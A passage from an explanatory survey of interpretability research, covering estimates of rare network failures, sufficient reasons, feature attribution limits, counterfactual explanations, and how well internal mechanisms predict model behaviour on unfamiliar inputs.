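Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of a very rare catastrophe. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds independently for one input in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and a tester who estimates it by running random inputs and counting catastrophes needs about 10¹⁸ runs. At a thousand runs a second, that would take around 30 million years. A tester who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each one separately and multiply the results, which takes about three million runs, or 50 minutes.

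Real networks have no such tidy description. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tested a more general method on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. They approximated how the activations in each layer would be distributed, starting with their averages and how they vary together, and carried this description forward to the output without running individual inputs. With the same amount of computation, their estimates of the average output were more accurate than those from random sampling, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage was larger for rarer events.

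These networks, however, were untrained and had random weights. The Alignment Research Center expects that a full account of a trained network's structure could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. A computer could use such an account to forecast rare failures, but the supervisor would get only the forecast.

### Do the worst cases matter in practice?

All these hardness results concern the worst case. They rule out a method that is fast for every network and every input, but a network trained to recognise rocks may be much easier to analyse than one built to encode a logic puzzle. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

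Attempts to compute sufficient reasons for trained networks suggest that the difficulty is real. The usual method goes through an image pixel by pixel, letting one more pixel vary each time. It then uses a verifier, a program that tries to prove facts about a network, to check whether the label could now change. If the verifier proves that the label can't change, the pixel is left free to vary. Otherwise, the pixel becomes part of the reason.

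With a perfect verifier, this method ends with a sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped, but a smaller sufficient set may still exist. For the example classifier and the input (1,1,1), *x₁* and *x₂* together are a sufficient reason and neither can be dropped, but *x₃* is sufficient on its own.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma and Urban, 2025) reports explanation times ranging from about 45 minutes per image for handwritten digits on a network with roughly 25,000 activations to over seven hours for colour photographs on a network with 230,000. For digits on the larger network, the explanation contained 452 of the 784 pixels on average, which is too many to be much use to a person. The verifier ran out of time on every one of those pixels, so it didn't show that any of them mattered.

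Their alternative is to let undecided pixels vary too, and to list them separately from the pixels for which the program finds a change of label. This cut the time for a digit from about four hours to 75 minutes, and the program found a change of label for 207 pixels. The reasons were no smaller overall, but the user could tell those pixels from the undecided ones.

Approximation saves more time. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) replaced the exact verifier with quick, pessimistic estimates of how far the network's outputs could move. If the label holds under the pessimistic estimate, it must also hold in the real network, so the reason is still sufficient, though it may include unneeded pixels. For one traffic-sign classifier, this produced reasons of 322 features in 7 seconds on average, compared with 338 features in 185 seconds for the leading exact method. On another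 of the four networks tested, the quick method's reasons were slightly larger. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) instead saves time by finding a reason for a shrunken version of the network, then trimming that reason while restoring the network in stages.

These guarantees are narrower than the original definition of a sufficient reason. To make the proofs manageable, researchers let each pixel vary only slightly, by at most 0.01 in the traffic-sign test, where pixel values normally run from 0 to 1. Such a guarantee would cover faint noise in the rover's photograph, but not a change in lighting such as the sun shining from the other side of the rock.

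### Reasons that usually hold

A user can also ask for less by accepting a reason that holds with a chosen probability. In the example, *x₁* = 1 gives the output 1 in 75% of completions, so a user satisfied with 70% needs only that feature. This reason is shorter, but not necessarily easier to find. Adding *x₃* = 0 to *x₁* = 1 lowers the probability from 75% to 50%, so a longer reason can be worse than a shorter one.

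A program that drops features one at a time can stop too early when a reason only has to hold with a given probability. In *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) describe a tree with three features and a target probability of 5/8. Dropping any one feature from the full set misses the target, yet dropping all three meets it. They proved that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can always find a probabilistic reason from which nothing can be dropped, even for decision trees. The same task is easy for trees when the reason must hold every time. In their experiments, however, general-purpose programs for solving logical formulas could handle practical cases of the probabilistic task.

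In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) avoid the search by training the network to provide its own reasons. Alongside each prediction, the network gives every feature a score, and the features that score above a threshold form the reason. During training, the network processes each input a second time with the features outside the reason altered. Training penalises the network for changing its prediction and for giving a long reason.

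For handwritten digits, the reasons contained 1.4% of the pixels, took about a millionth of a second to produce, and passed a sufficiency test in 99% of cases. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the reasons contained under 0.5% of the input but passed in only 81% of cases, and the network's accuracy fell by 4.7 percentage points. Existing search methods took two to four and a half minutes per photograph and passed in 77% to 91% of cases.

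The test searched for small alterations that would change the prediction, so a pass shows that the search found none but doesn't prove that none exist. The method also can't explain networks already trained in the ordinary way. Bassan and colleagues proved that, for those networks, even finding an explanation reasonably close to the smallest possible size is hard in the worst case.

### One decision or a whole dataset

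Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) found in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that a general account of a model can be easier to compute than a reason for one decision. They compared local reasons, which concern a single input, with global reasons, which identify the features that settle the output on average across many inputs. For neural networks and a fixed dataset, a fast method can find a global probabilistic reason from which no feature can be dropped. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can always do this for local reasons, or even guarantee a local reason within any fixed multiple of the smallest size.

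The example classifier shows where the difference comes from. Five of its eight possible inputs give the output 1, so with nothing fixed, 62.5% of completions match the output for (1,1,0). Fixing *x₃* at 0 lowers that share to 25%. But when we average over all eight inputs, fixing *x₃* at each input's own value raises the chance that a random completion matches the output from 53% to 81%, because *x₃* = 1 always gives 1 and *x₃* = 0 usually gives 0. On average, fixing another feature never makes the output less predictable, so a program can drop features one at a time without the problem that Arenas and colleagues found.

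A global reason of this kind doesn't explain why the classifier gave a particular rock its label. It also depends on the dataset, so it may not hold for rocks unlike those in the collection.

General statements become hard again if they must hold for every possible input. Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2025), in *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification*, studied conditions that an input must meet to receive a given output. In the example, every input with the output 0 has *x₃* = 0. If a bank's program approved loans only for men, being male would be such a condition, and finding it would expose the bias. Checking a proposed condition is easy for perceptrons and decision diagrams but coNP-complete for multilayer networks. A single approved woman would disprove the condition in the bank's case, but the number of possible applicants is enormous.

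## Why does explaining one decision not reveal the next one?

Feature attribution, which scores each part of an input by its contribution to the output, has long been the most common way to explain a model's decision. Unlike a sufficient reason, it proves nothing about other inputs, but people readily use it to guess how the output would change if a feature changed. Whether that guess is reliable depends on how the method calculates the scores.

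### How three methods arrive at their numbers

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which approximates a complex model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single input. To explain the label of a photograph, a program takes these steps:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
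3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its score for the label.
4. Find the weighted sum of a few patches that best matches those scores, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original.

The weights in that sum are the explanation. Because the copies are random, the weights can change from one run to the next. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys many variants designed to make the sampling more reliable.

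LIME can reveal a reason that helps people foresee mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which all the wolves and none of the huskies had snow behind them. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow that it had labelled a wolf. Ten of the 27 trusted the classifier to work well in the real world before seeing LIME's explanations, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

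*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a method based on a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. SHAP starts from the model's average output, reveals the input's features one at a time, and records how much each one changes the expected output. These changes can depend on the order, so SHAP averages them over every possible order. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of *x₁* and *x₂*, the starting point is (0,0) and the input is (1,3). If *x₁* comes first, the output stays at 0 until *x₂* is revealed, so *x₂* gets the credit for the rise to 1. In the other order, *x₁* gets the credit, so averaging gives each feature ½.

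Lundberg and Lee proved that only this way of sharing the credit meets three conditions they consider desirable. But the proof assumes some rule for what the model would output when part of the input is unknown, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the choice of rule affects the result.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, a method based on a model's gradients. The gradient at an input is the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes. Sundararajan and colleagues thought the gradient alone made a poor attribution. In their example, the output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so *x* gets no credit, although the output is higher than it was at *x* = 0.

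Their solution is to choose a baseline input *b*, such as an all-black image, and average the slope along the straight line from *b* to *x*. Multiplying the average by the distance travelled gives the attribution of feature *i*:

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*xᵢ* − *bᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*b* + α(*x* − *b*))/∂*xᵢ* dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ* is the slope for feature *i*. In the model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, *x₁* is the smaller all along the line from (0,0) to (1,3), so Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit. SHAP splits the credit equally between the two numbers. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

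### Same attribution, different behaviour

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the output for *x* minus the output for the baseline (or minus the average output, if the baseline is a set of inputs). It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

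With a single feature, completeness fixes the attribution at *f(x)* − *f(b)*. Take an input of *x* = 2 and a baseline of 0:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*(*x* − 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| −*x*(*x* − 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3*x* − *x*² | 0 | 2 | +2 | −1 |

The slope of *x*(*x* − 2) rises steadily from −2 at the baseline to 2 at the input, so it averages zero and Integrated Gradients gives an attribution of zero. If *x* increases slightly from 2, the first function's output rises, the second's falls and the third's stays the same. Someone who knows only that the attribution is zero can't tell which will happen.

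The last function is more misleading. Its attribution of +2 suggests that increasing *x* increases the output, but the function peaks at 1.5 and is already falling at 2. At 3 the output is back to 0. A rock classifier could respond to brightness this way, with a score that rises as a photograph gets lighter and falls once it is overexposed. The attribution correctly accounts for the difference in output between the baseline and the input, but the scientist wants to know how the output changes as *x* increases beyond the input.

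### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this weakness affects every complete and linear method, however many features the model has. The paper treats prediction as a hypothesis test. After seeing the attributions, a user must choose between two descriptions of how a model behaves near *x*, such as "raising this feature raises the output" and "raising it lowers the output". The user may follow any rule, including one that involves chance.

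The rule gets two scores. Its specificity is the probability that the user accepts the first description when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects the first description when the second is true. Both are worst cases, taken over all the models that fit the description. A perfect rule scores 1 on both, a coin flip scores ½ on both, and always giving the first answer scores 1 and 0. For any complete and linear method, the theorem states that

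specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

so no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The first two functions in the table show why. Suppose a user sees an attribution of zero and answers "raises" with probability *p*. The answer is right with probability *p* for *x*(*x* − 2) and 1 − *p* for its mirror image, so the two probabilities add up to 1 whatever *p* is. Bilodeau and colleagues showed how to construct such a pair for any two local behaviours and any attribution. They fix the model's behaviour near *x*, then change the function farther from *x* until the attribution reaches the value they want.

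The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature can vary over an interval around *x*, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. If the baseline is the training data, a single example outside that neighbourhood can be enough. Second, the class of possible models can combine any chosen behaviour near *x* with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size can do this.

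A worst-case result doesn't show how often attributions mislead people in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also considered a family of very simple functions, *ax*ⁿ − *x*, with *a* drawn at random from a bell curve. For suitable baselines, the sign of the attribution at *x* = 1 differed from the sign of the slope for between a quarter and a half of the functions.

### Tests on trained networks

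Networks trained on real data might still be regular enough for attributions to work. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of shellfish, and three were collections of small images. For 20 examples from each dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the outputs. These showed whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They then tried to answer the same two questions from the attributions alone.

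SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. On some tabular datasets, LIME and plain gradients did much better, probably because they depend only on how the model behaves near the input. On images, no method clearly beat guessing. But that result may not apply to explanations that highlight larger areas, because the image tests treated every pixel as a separate feature, and LIME added random noise to the pixels instead of greying out patches.

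The size of the unit also mattered for language models. Hong and Roth, whose sentence-based explanations improved another model's predictions, used a version of SHAP adapted to generated text. When the explanation named the most influential word instead of the most influential sentence, prediction accuracy rose or fell by at most about one percentage point. Naming three sentences instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points. Attributions can therefore help with prediction, which the theorem doesn't rule out, but nobody can rely on them for it without testing the particular model and task.

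Anyone who can run the model has a more direct option, which is to change the feature and see what happens. Suppose the question is whether the output responds at all when a feature varies over a range of width δ. A tester picks *n* values at random within that range and runs the model on each. If the output can change by at most *L* for each unit of change in the feature, the chance of detecting a response of at least ε is

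1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ

and the test never reports a response where there is none. With *L* = 1, a range of 0.05 and a response of 0.01, five runs give a 92% chance of detection. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. That is a lot for one question, but unlike the attribution it comes with a guarantee.

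### When attributions do support predictions

In a linear model, each feature has a fixed weight, and the output is the weighted sum plus a constant. If the features are independent, SHAP's attribution for a feature is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. A feature that is 2 units above average and has an attribution of +6 must have a weight of 3, so one more unit will add 3 to the output for any input. Even here, the user needs to know the average, because a feature with a positive weight and a below-average value has a negative attribution, although raising it would raise the output.

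Very small changes are another exception, if the user looks at the gradient. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for any model with a slope at *x*, the gradient can reliably show whether the output is sensitive to a feature within some small enough neighbourhood of *x*. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail even there because they also depend on a distant baseline. But the gradient doesn't show how small the neighbourhood has to be, and a change that matters to a person may lie well outside it.

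Some explanations of one prediction help a user predict others only if the user knows something else about the model. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) worked out what knowledge is enough. They consider all models of a given type that make the known prediction for an input *x*, and call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs. SHAP's attributions are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, and gradients are uninformative if it could be any smooth function. SHAP's attributions become informative if the user knows that the tree has few levels, and gradients do if the user knows that the function's slope and curvature are small.

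Being informative is a low standard, because an explanation can meet it and still leave most questions about other inputs open. Günther and colleagues conjecture that explanations of single decisions can be useful for every input only if the model is already simple. They have proved one version of this conjecture, for data in tables.

### Choosing explanations to represent the whole model

If one explanation covers too little, a user can look at several. Ribeiro and colleagues designed SP-LIME to choose a small set of explanations that represents the whole model. The program runs LIME on many inputs and records how much weight each explanation gives to each feature, ignoring whether the weight is positive or negative. Features that matter in many explanations count as more important. The program then picks the explanation whose features have the highest total importance, and keeps adding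 the one that contributes the most importance not yet covered, until it has as many as the user is willing to read. This always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested SP-LIME, which picks the documents to explain, on two classifiers that sorted texts into Christian and atheist. The first was 94% accurate on newsgroup posts like those it was trained on, but only 57% accurate on web pages. It relied on accidental cues such as the word "Posting", which appeared in the headers of many atheist posts. The second, trained without many of these cues, scored 89% on the posts and 69% on the web pages. People with no expertise in machine learning saw explanations of the classifiers' decisions on at most six documents. Most could tell which classifier would do better in the real world, and they chose correctly more often when SP-LIME had picked the documents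 than when the documents were picked at random.

This is a coarse prediction of which of two models will make fewer mistakes. SP-LIME is less suited to predicting a particular output. It ignores whether a feature counts for or against the label, so it treats two explanations as redundant even if the same feature has opposite effects in them. For the function *x*(*x* − 2), the local slope is −2 at 0 and 2 at 2. Once SP-LIME has picked the explanation for one of these points, the other adds no coverage, so the user may never learn that the effect reverses.

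*ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) chooses explanations by how well they predict. Each LIME explanation is a small model, so a program can apply it to other inputs and compare the results with the original model's outputs. The method searches for a few explanations that together leave the smallest errors and cover the most inputs. In tests on twelve datasets, about five explanations were often as accurate as the full set of 500. On the Adult dataset, the method matched or beat SP-LIME on inputs that neither method had used.

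The user still has to decide which of the five explanations applies to a new input, and Seppäläinen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no obvious way to do this. For inputs in the original data, they can choose the explanation that best fits the model's output, but for a new input they would need to know the output already. They instead used the explanation assigned to the most similar known input. On new inputs from the Adult dataset, a single linear model fitted to all the data had a lower average error than even the full set of local explanations, although that model was acceptably accurate for only about 60% of cases. The local explanations did better on the original data, so at least part of the difficulty is probably in choosing the right one.

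Showing the user more explanations doesn't remove the underlying limit either. Günther and colleagues showed that their negative results hold for any finite number of explanations if the model can be arbitrarily complex.

### Naming one change

A counterfactual explanation is a direct attempt at the third level. It describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* as a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect, without those people needing to know how the model works. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have offered one at £45,000.

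To find such a change, a program searches for an input *x′* that gives the desired output *y′* and is as close as possible to the original. It does this by minimising

λ(*f(x′)* − *y′*)² + *d(x, x′)*

where *d* measures the distance between the two inputs, and raising λ until the output is close enough to *y′*. Somebody has to choose *d*, which means deciding how many pounds of income equal one year of employment. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) identifies this as a key difficulty, because the scales of different features rarely correspond in a meaningful way.

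Wachter and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a small network that predicted law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They looked for the smallest change to each student's data that would have produced an average prediction. For one student with a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, that change lowered the grade average to 1.5 and the exam score to 38.4. When they adjusted the measure of distance for how much each feature normally varies, the smallest change lowered the grade average to 3.0 and the exam score to 34. Changing the measure shifted the explanation from grades to the exam score, although the student and the network were the same.

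A counterfactual also doesn't show whether the features it leaves out matter. In the same experiment, the explanations for Black students changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. The explanations for white students didn't change race, so a white student might have concluded that it made no difference. Wachter and colleagues warn against this inference, because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts a decision depends on.

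An explanation may also leave out other changes that would have altered the decision. Suppose a bank's program grants a loan if the applicant has a high income and a permanent job, or if they have a guarantor. This is the earlier classifier (*x₁* AND *x₂*) OR *x₃*. An applicant with a permanent job, a low income and no guarantor is refused and told that a high income would have changed the result. That is true, but a guarantor would have changed it too. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) defines a stricter kind of explanation, which must include all the nearest changes, here "a high income or a guarantor". The program then has to find them all instead of stopping at the first.

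Even the complete list covers only the nearest changes. If the applicant moves to a better-paid temporary job, they will have a high income but no permanent job, and the bank will refuse them again. The original explanation holds only if everything else stays the same. A guarantor, by contrast, secures the loan whatever the applicant's income and job. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) calls such a condition a global sufficient reason for avoiding an outcome. A global reason is much more useful for prediction, but it is a claim about every possible applicant, and such claims can be very hard to verify for a large network.

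If a counterfactual is the nearest one, no smaller change to the input would reverse the decision. But finding the smallest change can take an impractically long search, so programs often return one that reverses the decision but may not be the smallest. On its own, such a change shows the model's output for only one other input. Günther and colleagues showed that counterfactuals give information about further inputs if the user also knows a limit on how quickly the model's output can change.

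In photographs, the smallest change that would alter the AI's decision is often a pattern spread over many pixels that people can barely see and no real scene would produce. Designers of image tools therefore restrict the search to changes a person could recognise. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, but *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) finds that most image tools have no real way to produce a varied set other than rerunning the search from another random starting point.

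According to *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026), studies have generally found that people consider counterfactuals easier to act on than lists of important features, though a counterfactual that doesn't suit the person's needs may be worse than such a list. Acting on a counterfactual still takes knowledge that the model doesn't contain. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) object that a counterfactual shows people where they need to get to, "but not how to get there". They propose recommending actions instead, and using a causal model of the applicant's circumstances to work out what else each action would change. With a causal model, the bank could have foreseen that the applicant would lose their permanent contract by taking the better-paid job.

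## Why can systems that pass the same tests behave differently on new inputs?

The underdetermination that Lee and colleagues illustrated with their imaginary translation program affects predictions of a system's behaviour as well as explanations of its reasons. Suppose the applicants in a bank's records who have a guarantor are exactly those with a high income. A loan program that checks for a guarantor and one that checks income will make the same decisions about all of them, but different decisions about a new applicant with a guarantor and a low income.

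A classifier with three yes-or-no features has eight possible inputs, so if there are two possible labels, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for labelling them. Each tested input eliminates half of the remaining rules. After six tests, four rules still fit, one for each possible combination of labels on the two untested inputs. Training makes some rules more likely than others, but several of the likely ones may fit the same data. They are most likely to give different labels to out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike any in the training data.

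### Two rules for bracket strings

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, created this situation deliberately. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fit all the training strings. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. If *o(j)* and *c(j)* are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first *j* symbols of a string of length *n*, the rules are

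counting: *o(n)* = *c(n)*

nesting: *o(n)* = *c(n)*, and *o(j)* ≥ *c(j)* for every *j*

The string "())(" has two opening brackets and two closing brackets, so the counting rule accepts it. But its first three symbols include two closing brackets and only one opening bracket, so the nesting rule rejects it. Li and colleagues left all such strings out of the training data, which contained only strings that satisfy both rules or neither.

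The models had one to three layers and differed in other training settings, their random starting weights and the order of their training data. All reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar kinds of string. Li and colleagues then gave them 1,000 strings that the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects.

Sixty-six models accepted every string. Twenty-eight rejected at least 90% of them, though only three rejected them all. Another 18 followed a rule nobody had planned for, accepting a string if its first symbol was an opening bracket. The other 158 gave mixed answers.

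| String | In training? | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-symbol rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Yes | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| ((() | Yes | Reject | Reject | Accept |
|)( | No | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| ))(( | No | Accept | Reject | Reject |

The 18 models can't have been using the first-symbol rule on familiar strings, because it wrongly accepts about half of the familiar strings that should be rejected. An observer who listed the simple rules that fit a model's answers on those strings would therefore have left this one out. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training, and that the models later learned to override it only on strings like those they were trained on. Many one-layer models that ended up counting had seemed to use the rule earlier in training.

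Knowing how a model was trained only partly helps predict how it will treat new inputs. No one-layer model learned the nesting rule, while two-layer models tended towards it. But models that differed only in their starting weights or the order of their data could differ by more than 90 percentage points in the share of new strings they rejected. We also can't safely assume that a model has learned the simplest rule. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that people often expect to favour simple rules, pushed two-layer models towards nesting and the others towards counting.

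### Forecasting the rule from familiar strings

Li and colleagues next tried to predict which rule a model would follow on the new strings by examining its internal computations on familiar ones. A transformer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another. Each head gives every earlier position a weight that determines how much information it takes from there. These models produced their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so the researchers examined the weights there.

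The researchers looked for heads that separate positions where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones from all other positions. In "())(", this happens only at the third position, so such a head would give the third bracket either the most weight or the least. A head qualified if it did this in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a qualifying head went on to reject more than half of the new strings. Of all the models that did so, 68% had a qualifying head. To allow for how common nesting was, Li and colleagues also calculated the probability that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecast scores 1. On models held back for testing, a forecast based on the heads scored 0.85, while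 one based only on the training settings scored 0.95. But when the held-back models had a combination of depth and weight decay that was absent from the data used to build the forecasts, the forecast based on settings scored 0.54 and the one based on heads scored 0.73.

To test whether the heads carry out the nesting rule, Li and colleagues used ablation, which means disabling part of a network to see what changes. They made every head spread its attention evenly, then ran the new strings again. Some models had heads that always favoured the positions where closing brackets were ahead, and these models now followed the nesting rule less. Others had heads that favoured those positions only when the string also ended on one. These models followed the nesting rule more closely after the ablation, so their attention patterns had been suppressing the rule, even though the same patterns predicted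 that a model would follow it.

This reversal appeared when Li and colleagues sorted the heads by their behaviour on the new strings, where the heads also predicted nesting well. When they instead sorted the heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as they had for the main forecasts, ablation tended to weaken nesting for both types. A quarter of the heads of the second type changed their pattern on the new strings, which may explain some of the difference.

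Ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who tested only familiar strings might have wrongly concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

A second experiment used 79 larger models that turned statements into questions. The training sentences fit two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary. The rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". The first produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" and the second produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" Attention heads that focused on the main auxiliary in familiar sentences predicted which models would move it in new ones, with a score of 0.76. Disabling those heads changed the models' behaviour by less than one percentage point on average,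 so they had no measurable role in carrying out the rule.

### Does prediction need a causal explanation?

A projection-level explanation can therefore succeed without a correct comprehension-level one. Li and colleagues compare their method to genetic studies that link red hair to a person's response to painkillers. The link helps predict the response even if nobody has traced the mechanism. Philosophers of science call this position instrumentalism, the view that the purpose of a theory is to predict what we observe, whether or not the things it describes are real.

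A model's behaviour can be forecast without explaining it. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) trained copies of language models to forecast the original models' behaviour from a single transcript of their reasoning. One forecaster estimates how likely the model is to repeat its answer when run again. Another estimates how much removing each part of the prompt would change the answer. Neither forecaster gives a reason. For the small model Qwen3.5-2B, forecasts of how likely it was to repeat its answers had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the measured results. Forecasts by two much larger models that read the same transcripts, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had correlations of 0.22 and 0.27.

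But a forecaster is also a trained model, so it has the same problem with unfamiliar inputs. Levy and colleagues trained forecasters for another model on two of three subjects (factual claims, logic puzzles and mathematical word problems) and tested them on the third. For repeated answers, the correlations were only 0.24, 0.01 and 0.12. Further training on the third subject raised them to 0.54, 0.44 and 0.19, but that required data from the cases the forecaster was supposed to predict.

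Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, see this as a general weakness of prediction without causal understanding. A correlation may hold in every test and then fail when conditions change, and someone who doesn't know why it held can't predict when it will fail. In their view, success on a test supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other inner workings that would pass the test and then fail in use. Li and colleagues' results also complicate this argument, because what ablation showed on familiar strings often didn't carry over to new ones.

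The best evidence for Joshi and colleagues' view comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025). In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, they tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion weights, would answer correctly after they changed prompt details that should make no difference.

| Task | Changes to the prompt |
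|---|---|
| Pick out the name that appears only once | Chinese names; different wording |
| Decide whether a price is within a range | Another currency; typing errors |
| Name the country a city is in | Another language; different examples |
| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Options labelled "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on; an extra, misleading option |
| Pretend not to know the Harry Potter books | A longer passage; different wording |

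Their main method, counterfactual simulation, starts from an account of how the model solves the task. For the country task, the model works out the country from the city's name and then writes it down. The researchers find the part of the activations that carries the country by copying candidate parts from one prompt's run into another's and checking whether the answer changes to match. They can then test the model's answer to a new prompt:

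1. Run the model on the new prompt and record its answer, say "Japan".
2. Copy the part that carries the country into runs on several familiar prompts about other cities, which the model had answered correctly.
3. Check whether those runs now also produce "Japan".

If they do, the answer probably came about in the usual way, and the method predicts that it is correct.

Huang and colleagues compared counterfactual simulation with two established approaches. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it gave to its own answer. The other uses a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the activations whether an answer is right. On familiar prompts, the probe often did as well as the simulation or better. For the price task, it scored 0.96 when it read the activations at the end of the prompt, against 0.91 for the simulation, where guessing scores 0.5. When the currency changed,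 the probe fell to 0.63, while the simulation fell only to 0.86. The simulation was the best method in eight of the ten changed conditions, and its average score was about 14% higher than earlier methods' average.

The gap between confidence and simulation widened as the task became harder for the model. When the examples in the country prompt were all from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and confidence and simulation both scored 0.93. When they were all from Suriname, the model was right 72% of the time, and confidence scored 0.74 while simulation still scored 0.93.

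However, activations with a causal role did not always yield good predictions. In the price task, the score of a probe that used the causally important activations still fell from 0.96 to 0.69 when the currency changed. Some activations in early layers strongly affected the output but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computed them properly whether or not its final answer was right. Confidence also predicted better than the simulation on the longer Harry Potter passages, scoring 0.93 against 0.86.

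Li and colleagues' findings are compatible with those of Huang and colleagues. Li and colleagues show that a pattern can predict behaviour without causing it, while Huang and colleagues show that causal features usually predict better when conditions change. Li and colleagues used only familiar strings to predict how a model would treat new ones, before running it on them. Huang and colleagues had to run the model on each new prompt, and predicted only whether its answer was right. That would help a supervisor decide whether to trust an answer, but not predict what the system will do.

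Requiring a causal explanation also assumes that researchers can tell which explanation is correct. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three units each. The network computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 different parts of the network that could each compute this function alone, and each part had 536 consistent interpretations on average. In a wider set of networks, the median number of explanations found by this method grew from 38 with two units per layer to 910,000 with five.

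Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Similarly, a supervisor who only wants predictions can use any of several rival explanations of a network if they all make the same predictions for every new input. Otherwise, choosing between them is as hard as choosing between the two bracket rules.

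### How much small models can tell us about large ones

The bracket models had between 53,000 and 153,000 weights, and the question models about 19 million, far fewer than a modern chatbot has. They still show that models with equal test scores can follow different rules, and that a pattern can predict which rule a model follows without implementing that rule. Li and colleagues call the suppressing heads "a proof of existence" and don't claim that they are common.

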